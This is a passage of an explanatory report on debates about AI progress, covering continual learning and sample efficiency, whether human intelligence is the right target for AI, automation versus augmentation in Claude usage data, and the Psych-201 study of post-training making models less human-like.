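Retraining would be much more useful if models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed less experience to learn a skill. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is the high end of his range. At the low end, ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as a person gets.

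Patel argues that knowledge inherited through evolution doesn't explain the gap, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a trained model's weights. He thinks evolution gave people a good way of learning, but that they do most of their learning within their own lifetimes. Learning from sight and touch doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory information.

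Larger models learn more from the same data, so perhaps they need only grow. Patel uses a standard formula for how well a model predicts text to show that this won't be enough:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures the model's errors, N is its number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fitted to experiments. If a developer divides computing power optimally between N and D, the middle term is β/α times the last one. With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that is 82 per cent. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could grow by 82 per cent without raising the loss. The data needed would fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which agrees with Patel's rough figure of ten but is thousands of times smaller than the data gap between models and people.

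The calculation holds for predicting text, but text prediction may be the wrong thing to measure. Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that people would do far worse than models at predicting the next token, and that a small reduction in loss might greatly improve how quickly a model learns something new. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another commenter noted that people seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while models mostly begin by learning from text written by others. Some of the gap in learning efficiency may therefore come from how developers train models.

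Patel accepts that poor sample efficiency doesn't matter for common tasks. A model can train once on all the public code on GitHub and then write programs for millions of users, so the cost per user is small, though it would be absurd to train a person that way. Sample efficiency matters for tasks that few people do, or that each employer does differently. The share of such tasks varies widely between jobs, and Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

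### Slow adoption as a sign of missing ability

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption largely to firms, habits and laws. In his December essay, Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope", an excuse for what models can't do. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AGI would be able to do the same. Patel thinks AGI would fit in even faster. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer who found one good AI worker could copy it without risking a bad hire. Companies already hire people all the time, so he expects them to hire such an AI too.

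Byrnes's comparison leaves out skilled immigrants who can't start work quickly. A foreign-trained surgeon may wait years for a licence although she can already operate. Missing ability and slow institutions can both delay the adoption of AI, and Patel's argument mainly shows that institutions would delay it less if AI had the missing ability. Patel admits that AI has already been widely useful in programming, but this fits either explanation, because few rules restrict AI there and much of what a programmer needs to know about a project is in the code. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart in a job that has few legal obstacles but requires a lot of unwritten local knowledge, such as editing a podcast.

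### From one learner to many copies

Patel is much less sceptical about the long run. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For instance, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In December he expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought it would take another five to ten years to reach human level.

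Patel expects AI that can learn on the job to have very large effects because its copies could pool what they learn. A thousand copies that each worked for a week would together gain about 20 years of working experience. If a company could merge their lessons into one model, that model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks it might soon become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve further. People can't combine their experience this way, so even an AI that learned exactly as a person does would be a very different kind of worker.

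Pooling what many copies learn has limits. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants will each learn a lot and the next thousand less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds that progress would be slower if efficient learning needed a lot of computing power. Pooling also requires that many copies can practise at once. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that an AI couldn't learn to win a war by sending a thousand copies to a thousand wars.

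Patel also thinks the chance of a breakthrough in any given year will fall after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and he doesn't believe the supply of chips, electricity and money can sustain that growth beyond this decade. He thinks that if nobody has built an AI that learns like a human by 2030, the world could stay relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

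### Lambert's aeroplane

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is wrong to ask for AI that learns as people do. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he expects AI systems to learn continually, but in a different way. He compares AI to aircraft, writing that "we're no longer trying to build the bird". He says the industry already has the Wright brothers' aeroplane and is trying to turn it into a Boeing 737 as fast as possible.

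Lambert, answering readers on Interconnects, said that models can already learn within their context, so with more context, computing power and tools they will behave as if they were learning continually, even if their weights never change. One reader compared such a system to an amnesiac who relies on a very long diary. Another pointed out that a doctoral student in biology knows more than she did at school and is also better at approaching problems. Lambert conceded that Patel's proposal would make a better AI, but asked whether that matters if it is 20 years away.

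The comparison with aeroplanes is a good one, partly because aeroplanes can't land wherever birds can and people had to build runways for them. Employers could similarly adapt workplaces to AI. If laboratories agreed on one way to prepare slides, they could all use the same trained model, and the biologist's knowledge of her own laboratory's slides would lose much of its value. AI could then take over her work with slides without learning on the job. But agreeing on a standard is the kind of slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it is only worth the trouble for tasks that many people do. Even if Lambert is right that AI can do without human-like learning, such AI may spread more slowly than AI that could adapt to each laboratory's existing methods.

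A commenter called Nathan, evidently Lambert, returned to the subject on Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. He compared the focus on continual learning to the bad career strategy of working on one's weaknesses instead of making the most of one's strengths, and said that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research. Patel agreed that companies should keep improving what they have. But he thought that if models are already this useful without human-like learning, the prospect of models that have it is "far scarier and wilder".

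### Other limits and existing methods

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on existing methods too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests giving the model passages that Patel has already corrected, so that it has examples of his style at the start of each session. He also suggests that programmers explain an improvement in a comment beside the code, which might keep the model from undoing it. He says he doesn't know whether the comments work yet.

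He also points out how much people spend on training each other. An American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after a first degree, and many employees take years to become worth their salary. A firm that spent a similar amount training an AI for one job might get much better results than Patel did. This is plausible for medicine, where thousands of hospitals could use the same trained model, but less so for editing one podcast, because nobody would spend that much to replace a single editor.

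Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay, but doubted that an inability to learn on the job was usually what held AI back. He said that AI agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and that they typically failed because they were bad at working as agents or got confused. Remote Labor Index scores have risen steeply since then, apparently without any model that learns from its work as a person does, which somewhat supports his view. But the index doesn't test Patel's claim about employees.

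Greenblatt also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally unlike human learning. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that a model could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considered both differences of degree and said they were shrinking.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to speed up AI research, so that an advance that seems due in 2032 would come sooner. In December, Patel compared relying on automated researchers to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover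 how to build that ability into machines.

But researchers can build a machine with an ability they lack, as engineers did with aeroplanes, so AI could speed up research on continual learning without being able to learn that way itself. METR estimated that model improvement at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. If work on continual learning sped up by the same amount, Patel's five to ten years would become two and a half to five, and human-level learning would arrive between mid-2028 and late 2030. However, METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and learning a job from a few vague hints is hard to specify.

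Poor sample efficiency could also slow the automated researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such handicaps might make every step take 50 per cent longer, but that each step would still be shorter than the one before. A runaway loop that would otherwise take at most four years would then take at most six.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that AI still lacks something important. Patel interviewed him in October 2025 and published the conversation as *AGI is still a decade away*. Listeners have disagreed about whether Karpathy's ten-year estimate is for AGI or for AI agents that are useful as workers.

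According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's paraphrase of the interview, Karpathy said that language models lack continual learning, are weak with anything but text, and have no process for reflecting on what they have done. He thought solving these problems would require new algorithms, not just larger models and more reinforcement learning.

An employee needs nearly everything on that list. If Karpathy's decade is for agents that can hold a job, it ends in 2035, at the late end of the range Patel gave in December, and AGI might come later. If it is for AGI, useful agents could arrive well before 2035. Either way, Karpathy's forecast is more cautious than Patel's even odds for 2032.

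### What changed in 2026

By June 2026 Patel saw on-policy self-distillation as a possible way to get lessons from a session into a model's weights. The technique uses the same model as both teacher and student. After a week's work with the biologist, for example, the teacher would be the model with the whole week in its context. The student attempts the same work without that context, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions match the teacher's at each step. Nobody has to score the result, and the method is meant to change the weights only as much as the new skill requires, which should reduce forgetting.

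A more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, is to let the model practise in simulations it builds from what it has seen at work. An earlier system, EfficientZero, probably beat human novices at Atari games after two hours of play because it also played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. But a model rehearsing a difficult meeting would have to simulate the other people in it.

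Products that already learn from use do so much more narrowly. Cursor's programming tool updates itself from over 400 million requests a day, but from all of them it learns only which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel says no such product has yet learned different things for different users. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also says that models lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends, but argues that recent research may have brought models closer to learning by updating their weights than people assume.

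Patel now imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and add the lessons to its weights if the week went well. This is consistent with his bet on 2032, which requires an AI to learn as well as a person, though such a system would be a substantial step in that direction. He gives no results from a real job, so the research weakens his case for a long delay only a little. It doesn't affect his claim that whole jobs require such learning, which he repeated in August in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026), again using the analogy of saxophone pupils who pass notes to each other.

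Patel changed his mind about who would benefit. In December he expected rivals to soon copy the first company to make progress, so it would not gain a runaway advantage. By August he thought a company with the best model would attract more users, learn more from them and pull further ahead. Customers would also find it hard to leave, since changing to another company's AI would be like dismissing an experienced employee and hiring an intern.

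Large employers would probably get such an AI first. A computer runs a model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights, and Patel estimates that one recent model runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 requests at a time. A company with thousands of staff and agents could generate enough requests to run its own version efficiently. An individual with a personal version might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently, so a podcast with a few editors could be among the last employers to replace them with AI.

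## The dispute over whether human intelligence is the right model for AI

Patel thinks AI must learn as people do before it can replace most of them, while Lambert compares AI to an aeroplane, which doesn't need to copy a bird. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) goes further than Lambert. It argues that human intelligence is the wrong target for AI research, because people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality. One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent years leading AI research at Meta.

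### People as specialists

People usually call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as walk, plan a journey and think abstractly, and people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general.

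One paper argues that evolution made humans good at whatever helped their ancestors survive. Crossing a cluttered room feels effortless to people because their ancestors needed that ability, but it is hard for machines. Chess feels difficult because survival never depended on it, yet it is much easier for machines, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. The paper concludes that even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write software that beats him.

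LeCun also makes the point by counting. Suppose the eyes send the brain a million signals, each either on or off, giving 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A rule for recognising something, such as a cat, assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. If it takes 10^15 bits to describe a brain completely, there are at most 2^(10^15) different brains, and together they can apply at most that many rules. This is a tiny fraction of the possible rules, whose exponent has 301,030 digits when written out, compared with 16 for the brains.

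The arithmetic is right, but the limit applies to every finite machine. A system of 10^15 bits can't cover every possible rule for more than 49 signals. A computer with 10^80 bits, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe, couldn't do so for more than 265 signals. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless, so applying one means storing its answer for every combination of signals, and nobody would have a use for it. The count therefore doesn't show that people are more specialised than machines, or that they lack any ability worth having.

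### General and universal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun used that phrase on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, and Hassabis doesn't claim that people can do this. By general intelligence he means the ability, in theory, to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this.

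Turing's human "computer", who follows a book of rules with pencil and paper, could carry out a chess program and, given enough time, beat Carlsen. If the program needed a billion steps for each move and the person did one step a second, each move would take about 32 years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of what is possible. Following a program is also easier than learning to play well without one, and Hassabis's claim is about learning.

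Hassabis's better argument is about what people have achieved. He finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. According to the paper, people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved for and poorly outside it, but that range must be very wide if it includes aircraft design.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". LeCun dislikes the term AGI, but he believes human-level machine intelligence is possible and desirable, according to Columbia Engineering. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, Hassabis gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like current ones, and said it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, similarly said that models still can't learn from experience or produce real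 breakthroughs, according to The Decoder.

They disagree more about how soon the missing pieces will arrive. LeCun calls people who expect AGI in a year or two delusional. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI" able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028.

### A different target for research

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI with SAI can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be able to do all of these at once. Goldfeder and colleagues measure progress by how quickly an AI acquires new skills.

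They chose this definition because they think a goal should be achievable, testable and consistent with its name. They reject any definition that requires ability in every computable environment, because finite resources can't provide it. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, but they consider that definition too narrow to be called general. They think checking whether a system meets OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work would require an ever-growing set of tests.

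They base their case for specialists partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem, because the assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others. They also argue that a system with limited computing power will do better at one task if it doesn't have to use any of that power on others. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose.

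The theorem covers all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody needs to solve. Useful problems often have a lot in common, so learning to solve one can help with another. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, led the Remote Labor Index, which covers 23 categories of freelance work. A specialist might still beat it in any one category, but a client with varied work may prefer one good generalist to a specialist for each category.

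Goldfeder and colleagues answer such cases by arguing that some large models are specialised internally, because they send each input to only part of their network. By that standard, though, almost any successful general-purpose system can be called a collection of specialists, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against Goldfeder and colleagues' view.

Measuring how quickly an AI learns still requires choosing which new skills to test, and the paper leaves open which tasks are useful enough to include. An AI could learn quickly but stop improving at a mediocre level, so a test would also have to measure how good it eventually becomes.

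Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to Patel's position than their criticism of human-like AI suggests. They see people's real strength as the ability to adapt, which Patel finds lacking in current models. They also recommend giving AI an internal model of the world for planning, like the one people and animals are thought to have. They reject human abilities as the measure of what AI should do, but they want AI to learn at least as well as people do.

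### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't expect them to reach human-level intelligence. According to Fast Company (2025), he thinks an AI that can cope with the real world needs much richer training material than words, images and code, and a different design to organise it. He was raising $585 million for a new company at the time, so he had a financial interest in alternatives to language models, as Hassabis has in Google's models.

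Like a language model, the paper's preferred alternative learns from unlabelled data by making predictions. A language model predicts the next token. A system that learned from video in the same way might try to predict every pixel of the next frame, which would be hopeless for a tree in the wind because nobody can predict how each leaf will move. The paper recommends predicting a compact description of the scene instead, for example that the tree will sway and stay where it is. A robot with such a model could predict the results of several actions and choose the action with the best predicted result.

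LeCun also argues that a language model's mistakes accumulate as its answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, the chance of producing n tokens without one is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a language model makes one mistake in every thousand tokens, a 500-token answer has a 61 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that errors make long interactions brittle.

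This argument assumes that models can't correct their mistakes, but a reasoning model can notice an error and change its approach, and a coding agent can run its program and fix whatever fails. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The software tasks that models can complete have also grown from minutes to many hours long, although models still produce one token at a time.

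Errors can still accumulate when a model doesn't recognise them, as when a harmless timing mistake led one Vending-Bench agent to close its business. LeCun has identified a real weakness, but its severity depends on how well a model can check its own work, which his formula leaves out.

### The Turing Trap

LeCun and his co-authors object to imitating people because they think it limits what AI can do. In "The Turing Trap," Brynjolfsson objects because of what happens to workers if the imitation succeeds.

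He argues that workers get a share of the proceeds because employers need their work. When a machine can do the same work, employers have an alternative, so workers can't demand as much. If this happens to most workers, they lose political influence as well as income and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. But a machine that does what people can't do makes their contribution more valuable if people are still needed for the rest of the work.

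Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year and her work is worth $90,000 to her firm. If a machine can do all of it for $20,000, the firm has no reason to pay her more than that. Suppose instead that the machine can only search millions of transactions for signs of fraud, and she still has to question the people involved. If this raises the value of her work to $130,000, the firm has more to lose if she leaves, and she can ask for a raise.

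Brynjolfsson calls modeling AI on human intelligence a trap because AI researchers, business executives and governments have too much incentive to automate. He thinks machines that extend human abilities would ultimately create more value, since they make new products and services possible. But workers who have already lost their influence are in a poor position to demand a change.

In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) also wants to redirect AI from excessive automation towards helping workers. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* suggests that companies may be missing more profitable uses of AI because they are focused on replacing people. It compares them to the factory owners who at first failed to make good use of electricity.

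The bookkeeper gets her raise only if she is hard to replace, a condition the argument can easily overlook. If the machine lets any bookkeeper investigate fraud equally well, the firm can hire another one for $60,000, and the firm or its customers keep the gain. A tool that helps everybody can therefore weaken the bargaining power of the people who were best at the job. This danger seems real, because Siddiq and Zhang found that skill came to matter less to who got hired on Upwork in the work most exposed to AI.

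### How people use Claude

A language model is a good test of Brynjolfsson's argument because it learns mainly by imitating human writing. If imitation leads to substitution, we would expect people to use language models mostly to take over tasks.

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) classifies a conversation as automation if Claude does the task from one instruction ("translate this document") or with only brief corrections. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or uses it to learn.

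On Claude.ai, the chat product, augmentation and automation are close to equal. In November 2025, augmentation accounted for 52 per cent of conversations and automation for 45 per cent, according to Anthropic (2026). Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report, but its share then fell by 4 percentage points while augmentation's rose by 5. PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53 per cent in February 2026.

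Businesses that connect Claude to their own software use it very differently. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of these uses. By February 2026 that share had fallen sharply, according to Anthropic (2026). But by then Claude Code made up much more of the traffic, and it splits a programming job into small requests that the index labels as separate tasks. The fall may therefore reflect a change in what the index counted more than in how businesses used Claude.

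How much Claude decides for itself seems to depend more on the product than on the model. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but one human instruction in Claude Code. Even when all the products ran Sonnet, the difference was 0.26 points. A model that imitates people can evidently assist them or work alone, depending on the product it is used in.

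That counts against a simple version of the Turing Trap, but the index measures conversations, and Brynjolfsson was writing about jobs. If a translator revises every paragraph with Claude, the index classifies this as augmentation, even if she now does the work of three people and the other two have lost their contracts. It classifies a request to translate a menu as automation, even when the person asking would never have hired a translator.

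Anthropic's June report finds a hopeful sign in better-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns, so people were staying involved in the most valuable work. This is what one would expect if Claude complements experts, though it doesn't show how many experts an employer will need.

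The same report surveyed about 9,700 users. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. But they chose what to delegate, and a junior colleague who used to do that work might feel differently. More than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year, while only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own. The sample was far from representative, since roughly 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 per cent were women.

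Evidence from employers comes closer to testing Brynjolfsson's claim. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at Anthropic. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person after they adopted AI agents, while junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

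Human attention has become scarce as a result. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more and technical expertise less.

AI seems to complement people who already have that judgement and to substitute for some of the beginners who would have acquired it. Anthropic, which sells Claude, and its customers are unusually keen users of AI, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. But it fits a study Brynjolfsson co-wrote in 2026, which found that employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen well behind that of their peers. If the pattern holds, his worry about bargaining power applies mainly to people seeking their first job, who had the least of it already.

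### Replacement by machines unlike people

Brynjolfsson's remedy would not protect everyone even if companies followed it. Knitting frames and electronic calculators displaced people because they did the work well and cheaply enough, even though they were nothing like the people they displaced.

SAI, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, could learn to outperform people at any task people can do. It would therefore meet the AI Impacts surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence as soon as it had learned the tasks and become cheaper than human workers. Specialisation would not protect workers from being replaced. An accounting firm, for example, could replace its staff with one AI for tax, another for audits and a third to deal with clients.

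A machine that worked like a human employee could still replace one more easily, since an office would need little reorganisation to use it. However, the companies in *Working with AI* said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work around it, so the need to reorganise may not protect workers for long from machines that work differently.

The range of jobs an AI can learn matters more for workers than how closely it resembles a person. A machine that could learn any job would leave displaced workers with nothing to retrain for, whether or not it learned the way people do. Brynjolfsson is right that such a machine would weaken workers' bargaining power, but a company could build one without trying to imitate people.

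### Suleyman's two forecasts

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, appeared to change his mind during 2026 about whether AI will replace human workers. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), he predicted in May that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, and named accounting, law, marketing and project management as vulnerable. In October he wrote on X that AI would replace only about 5 per cent of what people do over the next decade. Business Today quotes him as saying that forcing AI to mimic human intelligence is a mistake, and that because the two are so different "the goal should be to pair them".

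The 5 per cent figure comes from Acemoglu. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* explains that Suleyman was introducing the first issue of *The Humanist Review*, a magazine published by Microsoft AI, and presents some of his remarks as a summary of Acemoglu's views. The sentence with the figure is almost identical to one in Acemoglu's December 2024 Mint article, *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*. It is therefore unclear how much of the post was Suleyman's own forecast, though Asianet Newsable treats it as his argument and a departure from what he said in May.

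Suleyman's forecast is compatible with Acemoglu's low figure, but not with Acemoglu's explanation for it. AI might be able to do most professional tasks by late 2027 while firms take decades to hand them over, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Acemoglu attributes his figure only partly to slow adoption. He also says that AI will take significantly longer than a decade to acquire the judgement, reasoning and social skills that most jobs need, and an AI without those skills could not match people at project management in 2027.

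Another reason to doubt full automation, according to Suleyman's post, is that even 99 per cent accuracy isn't enough. At that rate, an AI that makes 100 decisions a day will average one mistake a day, and has only a 37 per cent chance of making none. This is a serious problem when mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. But accountants and lawyers make mistakes too, and an AI that matched their performance would presumably make about as many. If employers demand fewer mistakes from a machine, human-level performance won't be enough to replace people, and Suleyman's forecasts become easier to reconcile.

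His October position is closer to what he said nearly three years earlier. In January 2024 he expected AI to make people smarter and more productive for "the next couple decades", but warned that AI tools were "fundamentally labor replacing" if left completely to the market, according to OODA Loop's *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (2024). On that view, somebody has to keep choosing to pair people with AI, because competition pushes toward replacing them.

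Microsoft is also trying to build AI far more capable than people. In an essay on what he calls humanist superintelligence, Suleyman says such AI should be contained, share human values and always serve human well-being. An AI could meet all those conditions and still do a professional's job better than she does. Her employer and the law would then determine whether she kept the job, since the AI could do it without her.

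## Psych-201: whether language models behave more like people as they improve

An AI that does an accountant's work doesn't have to make an accountant's mistakes. But a company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to a price rise needs the model to decide as customers do, even when they decide badly. Trainee psychiatrists who practise on simulated patients also need those patients to behave like real ones. Language models seem well suited to these uses because they learn from human writing, including its mistakes. Researchers can now measure what happens to those mistakes as developers improve the models.

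### Twenty-six million responses

The main evidence comes from Psych-201, a dataset that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Researchers contributed the data after a public call on social media. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every response. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, economic games, moral dilemmas and judgements about grammar.

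In one experiment, people see a compound and press E if it is an English word or R if it isn't. The person in the published example accepts "bloodshed" and rejects "bunkpunk", but also rejects "seaplane", which is a word. A program with a good dictionary would accept "seaplane" and so fail to predict this person's answer.

Binz and colleagues gave such transcripts to language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the person's actual response, given everything earlier in the session. They scored each response by its **negative log-likelihood**, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a closer match to people. A response scores 0 if the model gave it a probability of 100 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent, and 3.0 at 5 per cent.

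Suppose that 70 per cent of people give a biased answer to some question and 30 per cent give the correct one. A model that puts the chance of the biased answer at 0.6 has an average score of

−(0.7 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.63

A model that puts the chance at 0.05 scores about 2.11. Although this second model is much better at the question, it predicts people much less well than the first, and less well than a coin toss, which scores 0.69. No model could score 0 here, because people disagree. The best possible score is 0.61, for a model that puts the chance at exactly 0.7.

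Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched people's responses most closely overall, with an average score of 1.557. That corresponds to giving the person's actual response a probability of about 21 per cent. This is better than it sounds, because some experiments let people answer with any word.

### A small loss that keeps growing

Post-training made models worse at predicting people's behavior in almost every comparison. This held for all three model families that Binz and colleagues tested (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3), for small and large models, and for post-training that taught models to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images.

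Cohen's d expresses the size of an effect as the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. All three are below 0.2, which by convention counts as a small effect.

The loss has grown with each generation of Qwen, however.

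| Generation | Loss from instruction training (d) | Chance that the base model has the better score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 54.5% |

The last column converts d into the chance that a random score from the base model is better than a random score from the other model, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Someone chatting with the two versions of Qwen3.5 probably wouldn't notice a difference of this size. It matters more to a researcher who simulates thousands of people, because an error that always goes in the same direction doesn't average out.

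The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't show that today's assistants are less human-like than those of a few years ago. Assistants may have improved too, but by less than their base models. The trend also covers just four generations of models from a single developer.

The study used only open models, which anyone can download. Its method needs the probability a model gives to each response, and a base version to compare with the finished one. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't generally provide these, so the results don't show how much human-likeness the most widely used assistants have lost. Binz and colleagues also left out the chat formatting that normally separates a user's message from the reply, because even models designed for it did better without it. The same models are therefore probably somewhat less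 like people in everyday use than the main results suggest.

Describing the person to the model hardly helped. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people often tell the model whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any psychiatric diagnosis, where known. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. It was just as weak in experiments on child development, where age is known to make a difference.

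One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses. After fifty gambles, a model has learned more about someone's taste for risk from their choices than it could from their nationality. A description might help more with the first response than with the fiftieth, and an average over all responses would hide this difference. Earlier studies found that descriptions can make a model's answers resemble those of a whole population. A pollster could conceivably use descriptions to estimate how a country will vote, but not to predict an individual's vote.

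### Correct answers or less variety

Binz and colleagues think the loss occurs because post-training rewards a model for correct and useful answers, which overwrites some of what it had learned about how people go wrong. As this account predicts, reasoning experiments showed one of the two largest losses. The other was in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, where one would expect a model trained purely on human language to do especially well. Earlier studies had also found that the first large language models shared some human biases, which disappeared in models with more post-training.

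A simpler explanation is that post-training makes a model's answers less varied than people's without making the model more rational. In the invented example, suppose that the biased answer remains the model's most likely one, but post-training raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.99. The score worsens from 0.63 to 1.39 because the model now assigns almost no probability to the correct answer, which 30 per cent of people give.

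To test this, Binz and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely response matched the person's choice in experiments with a fixed set of options. In the example, the most likely response is right for 70 people in 100 both before and after post-training. If post-training only made responses less varied, this count should stay the same or rise. It fell, so post-training must also change which answer the models rate most likely. Less variety may still account for part of the loss.

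That result fits the correct-answer account but doesn't prove it, because a model's top choice could move away from people's choices for other reasons. Post-trained models did worse in every kind of experiment, including ones such as gambles where there is often no correct answer. Training models to process images also made them somewhat less human-like, and it is hard to see why that would make them more rational. Psych-201 could be used to test the account more directly. If training for correct answers is responsible, post-training should reduce human-likeness most on responses where people were wrong (rejecting "seaplane", for instance) and reduce it little, or even increase it, where people were right.

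### Training a model to choose as people do

The same research group had already shown that further training can make a model more like people. In 2025 it trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised mathematical models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

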